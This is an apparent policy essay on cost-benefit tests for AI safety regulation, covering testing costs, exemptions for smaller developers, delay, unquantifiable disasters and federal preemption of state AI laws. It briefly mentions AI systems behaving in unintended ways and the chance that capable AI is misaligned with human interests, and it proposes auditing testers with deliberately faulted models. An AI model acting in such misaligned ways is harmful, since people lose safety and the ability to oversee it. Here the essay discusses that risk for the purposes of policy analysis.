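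But a strict cost-benefit test doesn't guarantee that analysts will count innovation properly. FDA never put a value on the tests that its laboratory rule might have prevented. Analysts also have to subtract the harm that innovation brings from its gains. Jackson argues that countries compete over the long run to accumulate AI's benefits net of losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk well can be an advantage. If such losses offset $30 billion of the $150 billion, the month's delay costs $10 billion instead of $12.5 billion.

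Rules can also protect established companies, since a large developer can spread a fixed cost over more sales. If testing costs any developer $20 million a year, the three-year total of $60 million is 6 percent of AI spending for a company that spends $1 billion over that period and 0.6 percent for one that spends $10 billion.

A test of total costs and benefits wouldn't detect this problem, because the total is the same whoever pays. Exemptions deal with it more directly. The FRONTIER Act requires independent verification only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers that have spent at least $1 billion would still need a yearly compliance audit.

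Perhaps the best argument for a cost-benefit requirement is that agencies claim benefits without quantifying them, as the FTC did for its merger form. Some critics go further and hold that the state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson quotes this principle from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, and replies that it would invalidate a large share of existing law.

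Tokson also thinks the risk can be estimated in parts, by asking how likely very capable AI is, how likely it is to be misaligned with human interests, and how likely that is to end in extinction. He points to systems that have already behaved in unintended ways, and to species that people or invasive animals have wiped out. These precedents show that each part is possible, but they are too loosely comparable to support precise probabilities. An agency can still use them to explain a guess, and requiring it to publish that guess answers the complaint about missing numbers without making the rule depend on meeting a set threshold.

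### The case against a strict test

Opponents reply that costs are easier to count than benefits. The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* uses California's official cost assessment as a lower bound for the cost of AI rules elsewhere. A lower bound seems too strong a claim, since California cut its estimate for automated decisions by 83 percent when it narrowed the rules. The state never put a value on the benefits of fairer hiring or lending, so nobody can reuse an estimate of them in the same way.

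*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, partly because unquantifiable harms are hard to include. But the paper adds that other methods, including robust decision making, are largely untested for frontier AI.

The imbalance is smaller than it looks. Compliance costs are easy to count, but delay, the largest cost in the example, is nearly as speculative as the benefit. The 2024 essay opens with the worry that the method is biased against regulation and closes with doubts about that bias. A strict test could even favour regulation if the agency is allowed to count the worst disasters.

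A second objection is that **delay favours the status quo**. EPA's study of expert opinion on fine particles took about two years, and developers replace their models much faster than that. Suppose testing costs $2 billion a year and halves a 1 percent yearly risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, a benefit worth $5 billion a year. Waiting two years for a study would then forgo $6 billion in net benefits. But if testing also delayed each release by a month, the two-year wait would avoid a net loss of $19 billion, so waiting isn't always a mistake. A rough calculation like this one takes an afternoon, so the agency could publish one first and issue a temporary rule if the calculation supports it.

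Finally, **there is no data on rare disasters**, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that some may be of kinds nobody has imagined. A test that counts only measured benefits would block any rule against such a disaster until one had happened.

The lack of data also makes it hard to know whether a particular rule would help. The 24 experts in RAND's survey ranked mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising measures, and ranked voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks near the top. That ranking doesn't measure how well outside testing works, but supporters of the imagined rule still can't assume that it would remove a fifth of the risk. They could ask testers to examine models with deliberately planted faults and publish how many the testers find.

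### Decisions not to regulate

Not requiring tests of frontier models also has costs and benefits. In the example, it saves $14.5 billion a year and is the better option if testing would cut the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by less than 1.45 percentage points. That reduction is unknown, so officials must make an assumption about it whether they reject or adopt the rule.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the case for removing AI rules depends on three assumptions: that a lead over rival countries will last, that fewer rules mean faster progress, and that the result makes the country safer on balance. An agency that used this case to reject a rule could state its best guess for each assumption, such as how many months of lead the country would lose under the rule and how long a rival would need to catch up.

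The duty can't cover every rule an agency could have written, because there is no limit to them, so it needs a trigger, such as a withdrawn proposal, a rejected petition, or a warning from the agency's own testers. Phillips-Robins suggests a yearly report to OIRA in which each relevant agency lists the catastrophic risks in its field, gives expert estimates of their probability, and proposes what to do. The report would cost little and make inaction harder to defend. Court review would help less, since courts usually defer heavily when an agency declines to write a rule.

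The dollar threshold is also a poor way to decide which AI safety rules get full review. LawAI, a research institute, recommended full review of any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, even if it seems minor. That standard would have covered the Commerce Department's $1 million reporting proposal, and would also cover a cheap repeal of a safety rule.

### Decisions to override state laws

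Congress may also block some state AI laws. A draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not state laws on the use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would bar new state requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives no end date for that ban.

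The main argument for overriding state laws is that companies would otherwise have to follow many different ones. Tomkowitz reports that most small businesses in New York worry about this, though few of them would develop frontier models. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor on state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces.

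A break-even analysis could help test both sides' claims. Suppose an override saves companies $300 million a year in duplicated work. If the only harm at stake is a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the override is worth having as long as it raises the yearly risk by less than 0.03 percentage points. A federal law as strict as the state laws might not raise the risk at all. The baseline is hard to set because it includes laws the states haven't yet passed, which might have been better or worse than the federal one.

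Congress would have to impose this duty on itself or ask an office such as the Government Accountability Office to do the work. It would be odd to let Congress remove several safety rules without any test when an agency must pass a strict one to add a rule.

A three-year federal override of state laws would produce less information than the temporary rule described earlier, because nobody can compare states with different rules if every state has to follow the same federal ones. Congress could keep some of that information by leaving the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois in force for the three years and having an outside body compare their costs, incident reports and test results with those under the federal law.
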